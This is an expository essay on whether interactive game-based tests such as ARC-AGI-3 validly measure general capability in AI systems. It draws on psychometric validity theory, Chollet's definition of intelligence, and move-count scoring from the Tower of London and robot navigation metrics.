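# Validity of interactive tests of general capability in AI systems

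## What a test score claims and how interactive tests work

An interactive test of general capability puts an AI model in a small, unfamiliar world, usually a game, whose rules it must discover by acting. Some of these tests also hide the goal. The main example is ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds AI tests and runs prize competitions on them. Its score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people took when they first played the same game. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the official leaderboard is meant to help the public sense how close leading models are to human-level general intelligence. The foundation therefore uses a count of actions in games to support a claim about general intelligence.

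When ARC-AGI-3 launched, no leading model scored above 0.50%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% when it could use OpenAI's own features for keeping its reasoning between turns, and 62.7% through a more minimal interface. This rise could mean that models became far better at learning new things, or that the score depends on something narrower. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores is a reason to find out which.

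Psychologists debated what test scores mean long before AI models existed, and AI researchers have only recently begun to borrow their concepts.

### Basic concepts of measurement

A construct is an attribute that a tester wants to measure but nobody can observe directly. Planning ability is a construct, but the number of moves someone takes to solve a puzzle is not, because anyone can count them. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, described a construct as an attribute that psychologists postulate in people and assume is reflected in their test performance. Part of the present dispute is whether the idea also applies to AI models.

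Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of a particular trait or ability (the construct). The same score on a vocabulary test can be a good measure of how many words a child knows but a poor measure of the child's intelligence. For this reason, the psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of a score's meaning, not of the test itself. Whether ARC-AGI-3 is valid therefore depends on what a score on it is supposed to show.

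Reliability is the degree to which a score would stay the same if the tester repeated the test or built it from other items of the same kind. A bathroom scale that gives one person 66, 70 and 74 kilograms within a minute is unreliable. Classical test theory, the oldest statistical model of testing, treats every observed score as a true score plus random error, and defines reliability as the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. At a reliability of 0.8, a fifth of the variance is random error. Psychologists estimate reliability by giving the same test twice, comparing two equivalent versions, or checking whether the items agree with each other. Language models' scores can vary widely between equivalent versions. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on these models, cites differences of up to 76 percentage points in accuracy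 after trivial changes to a prompt, such as extra spaces or altered punctuation. A reliable measure is not necessarily valid. For example, tape-measure readings of head size are very repeatable but are a poor measure of intelligence.

One of the two main threats to validity that Messick names is construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that come from something other than the construct. It can lower scores, as when difficult prose in a science test makes poor readers fail questions whose content they know. It can also raise them, as when a musician in a sight-reading exam gets a piece they have practiced for years. Cronbach and Meehl showed how to roughly estimate its size. The square of the correlation between two measures is the share of variance they have in common (a correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 that they have no linear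 relation). Suppose a test meant to measure creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with such knowledge. Then at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, about 36% is a tentative lower bound on the relevant share. The share that reflects creativity is then between 36% and 84%, a wide range but more informative than simply calling the test valid or not valid.

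The other threat is construct underrepresentation, which occurs when a test fails to cover important parts of the construct. A driving test held entirely in an empty car park, for example, underrepresents driving. Messick thought that both threats operate in every assessment, so a critic needs to show the size and direction of a threat's effect, not just that some trace of it is present.

What counts as irrelevant also depends on how the tester defines the construct. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of what American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". Memory poses a similar problem in ARC-AGI-3. A model that loses track of a game has shown a real weakness if general capability includes deciding what to write down and carry forward. Otherwise, the minimal interface has added irrelevant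 difficulty.

### Three accounts of construct validity

Psychologists agree on most of this vocabulary but disagree about what it takes to show that a score measures a construct. Three answers have been influential, and each would require quite different work to validate an AI test.

Cronbach and Meehl answer with the nomological account, in which a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of lawlike statements that tie it to other constructs and, at some points, to things anyone can observe. To say what anxiety is, one states the laws in which it occurs. Their worked example starts with an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition, so the investigator gathers more evidence.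 X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how far painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class, career aims or values, though a measure of academic ambition should have some. The correlations with other signs of anxiety are convergent evidence, and the missing correlations are discriminant evidence, which counts most against the rival explanation.

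Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, defends this account for large language models (LLMs). In Freiesleben's procedure, researchers who want to measure reasoning write down what it consists of and how it should relate to other capabilities before they write any test items. They might predict, for example, that it correlates positively with working memory and hardly at all with emotional intelligence. They then build tests for the component tasks, run many models through them, and check whether the correlations match their predictions. For ARC-AGI-3, researchers would have to state in advance which other tests should rank models in much the same order and which should not. This procedure is easier to carry out with models than with people, because a researcher can put one model through hundreds of tests and few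 human volunteers would agree to that.

When a correlation doesn't fit the network, either the test or the network could be at fault, as Cronbach and Meehl pointed out. The best-developed networks also describe human abilities, and a model's abilities may be related to each other differently. Freiesleben accepts this but would still start from the human network, because readers will understand a word like "reasoning" in its human sense whatever the researchers intend. That seems a fair argument for reasoning, which psychologists have studied for a long time. But general capability in AI systems is a newer and looser construct, and its network would start with few known relationships.

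On the inferential account, which Messick proposed and the measurement theorist Michael Kane refined, validation evaluates how people interpret and use a score. Messick also included the social consequences of that use in validation. Kane's procedure is to state every claim between the observed performance and the final conclusion, then examine the evidence for each. The claims usually concern scoring (the performance warrants this score), generalisation (the score would be similar on other tasks of the same kind), extrapolation (the score indicates something about performance outside the test) and decision (the score justifies some action).

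Under the inferential account, an AI developer would have to validate each use of a score separately. One might use an ARC-AGI-3 score to rank models on a leaderboard, to tell the public how near human-level intelligence is, or to choose a model for a company's accounts department. Evidence for the ranking does not carry over to the other uses. Evidence from people does not carry over to models either. Lin argues that changing who takes the test changes what the score could mean, so a scale that works for people needs a new argument when a language model fills it in. Critics complain that the account spreads validity across so many considerations that it is no longer clear where validity is established. Freiesleben adds that it gives little help with defining the construct, which is a serious gap for general capability.

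*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a causal account, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer is valid on this account because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. An AI test that uses action counts to measure learning efficiency would be valid only if learning efficiency exists as a property of the model and differences in it cause the differences in action counts.

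Freiesleben thinks the causal condition is too demanding for AI research at present. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in certain ways. Researchers who look inside models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge. Lin gives the condition more weight, because good statistics don't establish what, if anything, a score refers to in the model. For example, a model may endorse the sentence "I worry about the future", but anxiety in people presupposes a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has shown that current language models have either.

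This objection applies less to action counts than to questionnaires, because whether a model finished a level doesn't depend on what happened inside it. But the objection returns when a low count is interpreted as efficient learning. Two models can finish in the same number of moves, one because it worked out the rules and the other because it had seen something very similar in training.

Freiesleben mentions proposals to treat the three accounts as complementary, which is probably sensible for AI tests. Researchers can use Kane's procedure to list the claims, but they also need some kind of network to work out which correlations to expect. The causal condition is hard to satisfy fully, but it gives researchers a reason to study how a model reached its score as well as the score itself.

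### Static and interactive tests

Most AI benchmarks are static. The test taker answers a question, and a program marks the answer. The first test in the ARC-AGI series, from 2019, works this way. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each grid up to 30 by 30 cells, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. These tasks can be hard, but the taker has all the evidence from the start. People need about 30 seconds for one of these tasks and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 successor.

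In an interactive test, the taker has to gather evidence by choosing actions, each of which changes the situation and may reveal something. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* page from the 2025 preview of the test argued that static benchmarks cannot cover the full range of intelligence, and that watching a system over many steps shows how far ahead it plans, how it condenses what has happened into memory, and whether it corrects itself. A static item with one right answer records much less of this behavior.

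There is a good case that interactive tests cover more of the construct, but their results are harder to interpret. The steps of a game depend on each other, so one wrong guess early on can waste dozens of later actions, whereas a wrong answer on a list of separate questions usually loses one mark. A long game also requires memory. For a language model, much of this is handled by the harness, the software around the model that passes it observations and determines what it remembers and which tools it has. A poor result might come from weak exploration, a mistaken theory of the rules, forgetting, or clumsy execution of a correct plan, and the total number of actions does not distinguish between these causes.

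### An ARC-AGI-3 environment from the player's side

ARC-AGI-3 calls each of its games an environment, and each environment consists of successive levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The controls vary by environment and are drawn from five keys, an undo action that restores the previous state, and a click on any single cell. The player gets no instructions, including on what the keys do.

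The player tries an action and looks at the result. A block may move, something may change in a far corner, or nothing may happen. Some actions trigger a short animation, but the grid stands still between turns, so the player can think for as long as they like. Only actions that affect the environment are counted, for models as well as people, so a model can reason and use tools without adding to its count.

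A level ends when the grid reaches a winning state, which the player also has to discover. The first level is a deliberately easy tutorial that even random key presses occasionally solve. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far with new demands. The design rules require at least six levels and more than one mechanic in each environment, and they describe merely repeating one idea at a larger size as a mistake. In tu93, for example, the player has to find a way through a maze-like environment while dealing with guards and moving patrols.

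The designers tried to avoid relying on acquired knowledge. The grids contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". The games do require "core knowledge", a term from developmental psychology for basic expectations that objects persist and collide, shapes have an inside and an outside, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. The environments have codes like tu93 for names because descriptive names might give hints. The designers aimed for games that a person can finish within about 20 minutes, and say that most take only a few minutes.

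Models play the same games with a little help from a standard prompt, which states that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win. The prompt does not describe what winning looks like, so the model still has to work out the objective. This is less demanding than setting its own goal in a world that offers none, because the model is told that an objective exists.

### From counted actions to general capability

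Cronbach and Meehl wrote that establishing a test as a measure of a construct takes "a rigorous (though perhaps probabilistic) chain of inference". In the validity argument for ARC-AGI-3, this chain runs from a count of actions to a score, from the score to efficiency at learning new tasks, and from that efficiency to general capability.

Suppose a model finishes a level in 40 actions and the human baseline, the number of actions used to represent human performance on that level, is 20. RHAE (Relative Human Action Efficiency), the scoring formula of ARC-AGI-3, squares the ratio of 20 to 40, so the model scores 25% for the level. This score describes only the model's performance on that level. Accepting it as a fair summary means accepting that actions are the right thing to count, that there is a good reason to square the ratio, and that the people who supplied the baseline were a sensible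 comparison group.

The next claim is that a score averaged over many levels and environments indicates how efficiently the model learns new tasks. This claim depends on more separate facts than any of the others. The model would have to get about the same score on another run and on other environments of the same kind. The environments would have to be new to it, which is why the foundation keeps most of them private. The model would also have to have won by working out the rules, under test conditions that neither handicapped it nor did part of the work for it.

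Inferring general capability from the score assumes that a system that learns small grid games efficiently also learns other things efficiently, including things with no grid, fixed rules or winning state. Scoring the test more carefully cannot support this assumption, which needs evidence from outside the test, such as agreement with other measures and with performance on real work.

Strong evidence for one link does not make up for weak evidence for another. Even with flawless scoring and perfectly repeatable results, the inference to general capability would fail if the games measured only a narrow skill.

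Conclusions from high and low scores also depend on different assumptions. In the 2025 preview, ARC Prize argued from low scores that there was no artificial general intelligence (AGI) as long as a wide gap remained between people and machines. That inference requires that any generally capable system would do well, and it fails if irrelevant difficulty, such as an interface that makes a model forget, holds a capable system back. Inferring general capability from a high score requires that only a generally capable system would do well. Prior familiarity with similar games or narrow coverage could undermine that inference, and ARC Prize does not draw it. In its September report, ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that the model is AGI, and points out that the environments have a tightly bounded format, with deterministic mechanics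 and closed-ended goals.

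## What "general capability" means in these tests

Checking the last claim in that chain, that efficient play indicates general capability, requires a definition of general capability. Many makers of AI tests do not give one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks to see how well they were built. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 to 2,189. A language model screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522, and 29 specialists read these and kept 445. For each benchmark, the specialists recorded what it was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its makers concluded. Two reviewers coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the percentages are approximate.

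About 78% of the papers defined the ability they tested, but 47.8% of those definitions were for abilities whose meaning is contested. About two in five benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition. In 61% of cases, the ability combined several smaller ones. Just over half of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

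Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. The first is that test makers should define the ability they are testing, state what they leave out and measure its components separately. They should also keep unrelated difficulties, such as strict answer formats, from affecting the score, and choose tasks that represent the whole range of the ability. The remaining recommendations are to acknowledge the limits of any reused data, prepare for test material leaking into training data, compare models statistically, analyse the models' errors, and argue explicitly that the test is valid. ARC-AGI-3 is too recent for the review to cover, but the ARC series started out better than most tests on the first recommendation because it had a formal definition.

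### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, proposed that definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He was objecting to tests of skill. We can safely infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because people have to learn chess, and learning it takes abilities that are useful elsewhere. The same inference fails for Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, because its methods worked only for chess and similar board games.

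Developers can also raise a system's skill at a task by giving it more training data. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent by this definition.

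The formal version measures information by the length of computer programs. The algorithmic complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain game well enough is 1,000 bits long, and a system's built-in knowledge reduces what is missing to 700 bits. That knowledge then supplies 30% of the solution. In simplified symbols, the measure is:

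I = average over tasks of [ V × G / (P + E) ]

- V is the value of reaching a sufficient level of skill at the task. The tester chooses it, and can give tasks that don't matter to people a value of zero.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts practicing.
- E stands for experience, the relevant new information the system receives during practice, as a share of the solution. Information that the system fails to absorb counts again when it comes round again, so slow learners accumulate more experience.
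- G is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution still missing from the initial system combined with the shortest program that does perfectly in practice. If that program is also good enough in the final test, G is zero.

The full formula also weights each possible course of practice by its probability and counts only those that lead to sufficient skill. A system that succeeds half the time therefore loses credit.

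Three hypothetical systems all end up able to do a task with a V of 1. The first starts with 30% of the solution, gets 20% from practice and has to generalise the remaining 50%, so its result is 0.5 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 1. The second starts with the same 30% but learns more slowly. It needs the same practice information three times, so its result is 0.5 / (0.3 + 0.6), or about 0.56. The developers of the third built in 90% of the solution. It gets 5% from practice and generalises the last 5%, so its result is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.05. Prior knowledge lowers the third system's result both by increasing P and by leaving less to generalise.

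No program can compute algorithmic complexity in general, so nobody can apply the formula directly. Chollet presented it as a guide for research and test design, not as the one true definition.

Chollet also argues that no intelligence is general in an absolute sense. A physically fit person can run, swim and climb but could not cope with the surface of Venus, and Chollet thinks human intellect is similarly specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but bad at finding the longest one. "General" in this definition therefore means covering the range of tasks within human experience.

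### What ARC-AGI-3 keeps and leaves out

ARC-AGI-3 keeps the central idea, as the foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does. The scoring also has a precedent in the 2019 paper, where Chollet listed weaknesses of the first ARC test and suggested an interactive alternative. The test taker would request new examples and receive feedback until it could answer reliably, and its score would depend on how much feedback it needed.

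ARC-AGI-3 uses the number of actions as a proxy for E. E measures useful information, but a key press that reveals nothing adds as much to the action count as one that reveals the main rule. The count also includes moves that only carry out a plan the player has already worked out. Comparing models with people corrects for some of this, since people have to make those moves too.

RHAE has no term for P, so the score doesn't account for pretraining. The designers compensate by using games that require only core knowledge. Chollet was stricter in 2019, writing that systems with more extensive priors than a test assumes should not take it. Language models, with their enormous training corpora, clearly have more extensive priors than these games assume. The best defence of testing them anyway is that P counts only knowledge relevant to the task, and if the games are new, most of what a model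 learned in pretraining is irrelevant. But if two models took the same number of actions and only one had trained on thousands of similar games, RHAE would rate them equally, whereas Chollet's formula would favour the one without that training.

There is no term for G either. The closest equivalent is the designers' check for similarity between pairs of environments. They considered two environments too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs joined together. This check applies the idea behind algorithmic complexity, but it compares the games with each other, not with what a model has seen in training.

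Chollet's formula also omits computation, time, energy and risk, though the 2019 paper lists them as resources that other definitions might include. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, action efficiency covers data, time, computation and risk in one measure. That is partly right for risk, because fewer moves mean fewer chances to lose, but it is hard to accept for time and computation, because a model can reason between moves without lowering its score. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 environments, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The leaderboard shows a model's cost on a separate axis, but cost does not affect RHAE.

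### Four components in one number

The foundation divides what it calls agentic intelligence into four components. A player might, for example, have to push a block onto a square of the same colour without knowing at the start that this is the goal.

- Exploration is getting information by acting, such as trying each key to see what moves.
- Modelling is turning those observations into an account of the rules that predicts what will happen next, such as that blocks slide until they hit a wall.
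- Goal-setting is working out which state to aim for, in this case the block on the matching square.
- Planning and execution means finding a sequence of moves that leads there, and correcting it when something unexpected happens.

The foundation has somewhat changed how it describes goal-setting. In the launch paper, it referred to the agent's "own intrinsic drive", while in the September report on GPT-6 Astra, it referred to identifying target states when rewards are sparse. The later wording fits the games better because each level already has a winning state.

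Action efficiency combines all four components into a single count, which the foundation calls an "opinionated decision". There are good reasons for it, since a single count penalises systems that try everything blindly and allows a direct comparison with people. But a player who spends 30 actions exploring and 10 carrying out a plan gets the same score as one who spends 10 exploring and 30 on a clumsy plan. Someone choosing a model to investigate unfamiliar equipment, where each trial is expensive, would want to know which of these players the model resembled.

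But strength in one component can't fully make up for weakness in another. A player who never discovers the goal will probably not finish the level, no matter how well they plan. In this respect the count resembles the idea of general intelligence in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which requires a system to be adequate in every domain. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components of a composite ability separately, but accept that a combined measure can also be useful. For ARC-AGI-3, one number is probably enough to rank models, but it is a poor description of what any of them can do.

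### Three neighbouring constructs

People often use "general intelligence" or "AGI" to mean things other than efficient learning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement and argues that the main ones measure different quantities.

The first alternative is breadth of knowledge and ability. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems from 0% to 100% across the abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchical model of human cognition that psychologists use to design IQ tests. Knowledge raises the score regardless of how much training it took to acquire. Systems scored high where knowledge helps and very low on storing new long-term memories.

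Economic usefulness is another construct, judged by whether AI replaces human labour. A model can be economically useful without learning efficiently. If a company can train a model on millions of invoices for less than it pays its clerks, the model is useful even if it learned slowly.

"Human-level AI" usually means AI that has reached a human level of performance. *Levels of AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, rates systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. A system could reach human level through a huge amount of training and still learn slowly, while a bright ten-year-old learns quickly but performs below an adult professional at most jobs.

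Aguilera Briones applied the competing definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the definition based on task performance supported the claim. The definitions based on human ability profiles and on learning efficiency did not, and the economic one was inconclusive without data on labour. One person did all the scoring, so the individual verdicts are open to dispute, but they show how much the answer can depend on the definition.

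### Two hard cases

Two imaginary systems make the differences clearer. One learns very fast, but only in grid games. The other does expert work in many fields but learns new games slowly.

| Meaning of "generally capable" | Fast learner, grid games only | Expert worker, slow at new games |
|---|---|---|
| Learns efficiently across human tasks | No | Doubtful |
| Has broad knowledge and ability | No | Mostly |
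| Is economically useful | Hardly | Yes |
| Performs at human level | Only in games | Yes, in its fields |
| Likely ARC-AGI-3 score | High | Low |

The fast learner is not generally capable in any of these senses, yet it would do well on ARC-AGI-3. StochasticGoose, which won a 2025 preview competition for the test, was a modest real example of such a specialist. It was a small neural network, built only for this kind of game, that learned to predict which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. When the full test later launched, leading language models scored at most 0.50%, though the comparison is rough because the games were different.

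Chollet's definition can deal with this case because it ties intelligence to a scope of tasks, and grid games are a narrow scope. RHAE samples only grid games, so it cannot show whether a system's ability is limited to them. The foundation instead excludes systems specially prepared for the test from its official leaderboard. This rule is sensible, but it means that part of the evidence for generality comes from knowing how a system was built. Similarly, in the chess example, a person's skill is informative only because of what we already know about how people learn.

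The expert worker resembles the leading models of March 2026. They were already so good at coding that the foundation predicted such agents would transform software engineering. Their weakness also appeared outside ARC-AGI-3. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 games adapted from popular apps. Each of 106 people played ten of the games, for two minutes per game. The models got the same game time, a description of each game, a place to keep notes, and pauses to think. The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score, and the models made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games. They did worst on games that relied heavily on memory, planning or learning how the game's world worked.

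The foundation's explanation was that models reason well only where their training has covered the subject and a program can check the answers exactly, as in coding. On this view, expert work mainly reflects what the training covered, and an unfamiliar game shows what a model can do without that coverage. This position is coherent, but it would mean calling a system that could do dozens of skilled jobs low in general capability, which most people would find odd. "Broadly skilled but slow to learn new games" would be a clearer description. GPT-6 Astra's results in September show that the leading models no longer fit that description, at least for games of this kind.

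### The argument from new games to general capability

*Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025), which Chollet co-authored, gives one of the fullest explanations of why small games might be expected to reveal general capability. Its argument and the one in *AI GameStore* can be reconstructed as five premises, each of which faces a serious objection.

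The game is new to the player, so playing it efficiently requires learning. Ying and colleagues require the rules, the properties of objects or the goals to be unknown, hidden or changing, so a new level of a familiar game doesn't qualify. An objection is that games stop testing adaptation as systems gain experience with the mechanics, which is why the paper proposes a process that keeps generating new games.

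**Learning a game efficiently requires a model of how it works.** The evidence comes mainly from research on people, who form hypotheses about a new environment and choose actions that test them. In one study that Ying and colleagues cite, people explored new games in a targeted way, while a standard learning algorithm wandered widely. But machines may not need the abilities people use. Newell, a pioneer of AI, noted in 1973 that chess involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and Deep Blue later won without most of them. Ying and colleagues accept that a system might adapt by matching patterns from very diverse training, and that success at a game does not directly measure how good the player's model of it is.

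**The games represent the range of new tasks that people face.** The strongest version of this premise is in *AI GameStore*, which proposes testing machines on all the games that people could invent and enjoy. It argues that games are miniatures of real activities, so a system that excelled at all of them would have the abilities needed in human life. That is plausible for all conceivable games, but no test comes close to covering them. The paper describes its own 100 games as mostly casual and quick to learn, and as covering only a restricted part of the whole. The 2025 paper calls for games with other players whose beliefs and intentions matter, and for some in which the player learns from instructions or demonstrations, but ARC-AGI-3 has neither.

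ARC Prize, which designed ARC-AGI-3, concedes much of this objection. It calls the environments deterministic and closed-ended, and says they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same state always has the same result, so one well-chosen trial can settle a question about the rules. A doctor trying a treatment or a shop changing its prices may need many trials to separate an effect from chance. In a closed-ended game, somebody has already decided what counts as success, whereas much of the difficulty in research or management lies in deciding what is worth doing.

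**A system that learns these games efficiently will learn other things efficiently.** This looks like the weakest of the five premises. In people, scores on very different mental tests correlate, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, *g*. In 2019 Chollet argued that because people's results on similar intelligence tests predict success across cognitive tasks, a machine that solved the first ARC test at human level should also be widely useful. He called these claims "highly speculative" and listed the test's lack of established validity among its weaknesses. The human correlations are weak support for a claim about machines, because people's abilities may correlate for reasons that do not apply to a model, such as their similar brains and upbringing. Whether a general factor also runs through models' scores is a separate statistical question.

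One possible premise is that general capability consists of efficient learning. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that "learning" is too vague, since learning from labelled examples differs from learning by interacting with an environment, and a system might be good at only one. It also objects that the definition assumes a constant rate of learning. A learner that started slowly and then overtook everyone would do poorly on a short test. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. This weaker premise is much easier to defend. It would make efficient play in new games one of several signs of general capability, alongside what a system knows and what work it can do.

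## Scoring by the number of actions

The validity argument for ARC-AGI-3 starts with the claim that a score based on the number of actions fairly summarises how well a model played. Psychologists have counted people's moves in puzzles for decades, and robotics researchers have scored robots by the length of their routes. The ARC Prize Foundation modelled RHAE on one of these robotics measures. Experience with the older tests helps explain when a count of moves is a good measure.

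### The Tower of London

The Tower of London is a puzzle that the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice introduced to study planning. Three coloured balls sit on three rods, which have room for one, two and three balls. The test taker has to turn a given start state into a given goal state by moving one ball at a time. Each problem has a minimum number of moves. Someone who takes eight moves on a problem that needs only five has made three excess moves.

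The original set has 12 problems, which need between two and five moves. *Virtual Reality Training of Social Skills in Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorder* describes the usual scoring, which gives one point for a problem solved in the specified number of moves and none otherwise. This rule makes sense for measuring planning, because a person who has planned the whole sequence correctly needs no extra moves, while a person who shifts balls about until the goal appears usually needs several. The number of extra moves is harder to interpret. One wrong first move might add two moves on one problem and five on another, so the number partly reflects the layout of the puzzle.

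All-or-nothing scoring discards information, however. Jaschke, Honing and Scherder (2018) devised a graded score in *Exposure to a musically-enriched environment* to distinguish more finely between children. Harder problems are worth up to three points, and each excess move takes off 10%, so two excess moves on a three-point problem leave 2.4 points. RHAE also gives partial credit for inefficient solutions and more weight to harder stages.

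The 12 original problems were an unreliable test. *Assessing Planning Ability Across the Adult Life Span* (Unterrainer, Rahm and colleagues, 2019) cites an internal consistency of .25 for them. Internal consistency estimates reliability from how well the items agree, and a value of .25 means that about three quarters of the variance in scores is random error.

Researchers improved the test by choosing better problems. One group tried a large pool of problems and kept the 30 whose results agreed best with the total score. This version had a consistency of .79. Another group, whose work led to the Freiburg version, started from the problem space, a map of all possible arrangements of the balls and the moves between them. Two problems with the same minimum number of moves can look very different on this map. *Exhaustive Exercise Alters Thinking Times in a Tower of London Task* lists three features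 that the Freiburg version controls: the goal hierarchy (how clearly the goal state shows which ball to place first), the search depth (how many preparatory moves come before placing that ball) and the number of equally short solutions.

The second group first selected 32 problems of four to seven moves, which had a consistency of .69. It then cut the set to 24 problems of four to six moves, and consistency rose to .73. Longer tests are usually more reliable, but length explains only part of the improvement over the 12-item test, which had a consistency of .25. By the standard formula, doubling that test's length with similar items would raise its consistency to only .40.

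Unterrainer and colleagues then gave the 24 problems to 7,703 people aged 40 to 80 in and around Mainz, Germany. They confirmed that reliability was above .70 and published norms that let clinicians compare a person's result with those of people of the same age, sex and education.

Some tower tests remain less reliable. The Tower test in the Delis-Kaplan battery, a widely used set of neuropsychological tests, combines moves and time in one score. *Iowa Gambling Task performance in individuals with schizophrenia* (Orm, Øie and Haugen, 2024) reports that people's scores on two attempts at the test correlate at only .41 to .51. A move count can therefore be precise for one attempt but still be an unreliable measure of the person.

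Unterrainer and colleagues also discuss evidence that early problems may draw on different abilities from later ones, because people are still developing a strategy. This effect is unwanted in a planning test, and a longer test reduces it, but developing a strategy is a large part of what ARC-AGI-3 is designed to measure. Tower of London players see the goal from the start, know the rules and, in the Freiburg version, know the minimum number of moves. Their move count measures planning with hardly any exploration, so it is much easier to interpret than an action count from a game with hidden rules.

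### Scoring by path length

Navigation researchers use distance much as puzzle researchers use moves. In *Sea Hero Quest*, a mobile game built to study navigation, the player memorises a map and then steers a boat to a series of buoys. The score is the distance travelled, and a shorter route is better.

*Virtual navigation tested on a mobile app is predictive of real-world wayfinding* (Coutrot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) compared this score with wayfinding in real cities. Young adults played selected levels on a tablet. They also had up to a minute to memorise a street map, then looked for a series of doors while a phone recorded their route. The researchers adjusted the street distance for the number of doors each person found. With outliers removed, distance in the game correlated with distance on the streets at .46 among 23 people in London (about 21% shared variance) and .57 among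 26 people in Paris (about 32%). The correlation was stronger for harder levels, and controlling for familiarity with video games did not change the results.

This is decent evidence that path length can track a real ability, though the street task was a close copy of the game. Goodroe, Fernandez Velasco and colleagues (2025) repeated the London study with 20 people aged 54 to 74 in *Predicting real-world navigation performance from a virtual navigation task in older adults*. Only one of the four levels predicted street performance, with a correlation of .41. The other three correlations were between −.20 and −.06. On the hardest level, only one person finished before an arrow appeared to help them. With so few people, even the .41 is uncertain (its 95% confidence interval runs from −.06 to .75), but it is plausible that path length is a poor measure of navigation ability for people who find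 a level trivial or hopeless.

For robots, the standard measure is Success weighted by Path Length (SPL), which Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended on behalf of a working group. A robot gets nothing for a trip on which it fails to reach the goal. For a successful trip, it gets the shortest possible distance divided by the distance it travelled:

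SPL = average over trips of [ S × L / max(P, L) ]

Here S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, L is the length of the shortest path, and P is the length of the robot's path. A robot that takes the shortest path on half its trips and fails the rest scores 0.5, the same as one that always arrives but travels twice as far as necessary.

SPL became a key metric in the field, but *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) listed several flaws. A robot that stops just short of the goal scores zero, the same as one that never moved. Turning on the spot adds no distance, so a robot can survey a whole room without lowering its score. A small detour also lowers the score more on a short route than on a long one, because it is a larger share of the distance. These three flaws all have counterparts in RHAE.

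Anderson and colleagues also recommended that a robot should have to signal that it has reached its goal, because otherwise it might stumble on the goal without recognising it. ARC-AGI-3 instead ends a level automatically when the grid reaches a winning state, and its designers try to make lucky wins rare. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although easy first levels can be exceptions. For the first level of the environment ls20, the chance is 1 in 355.

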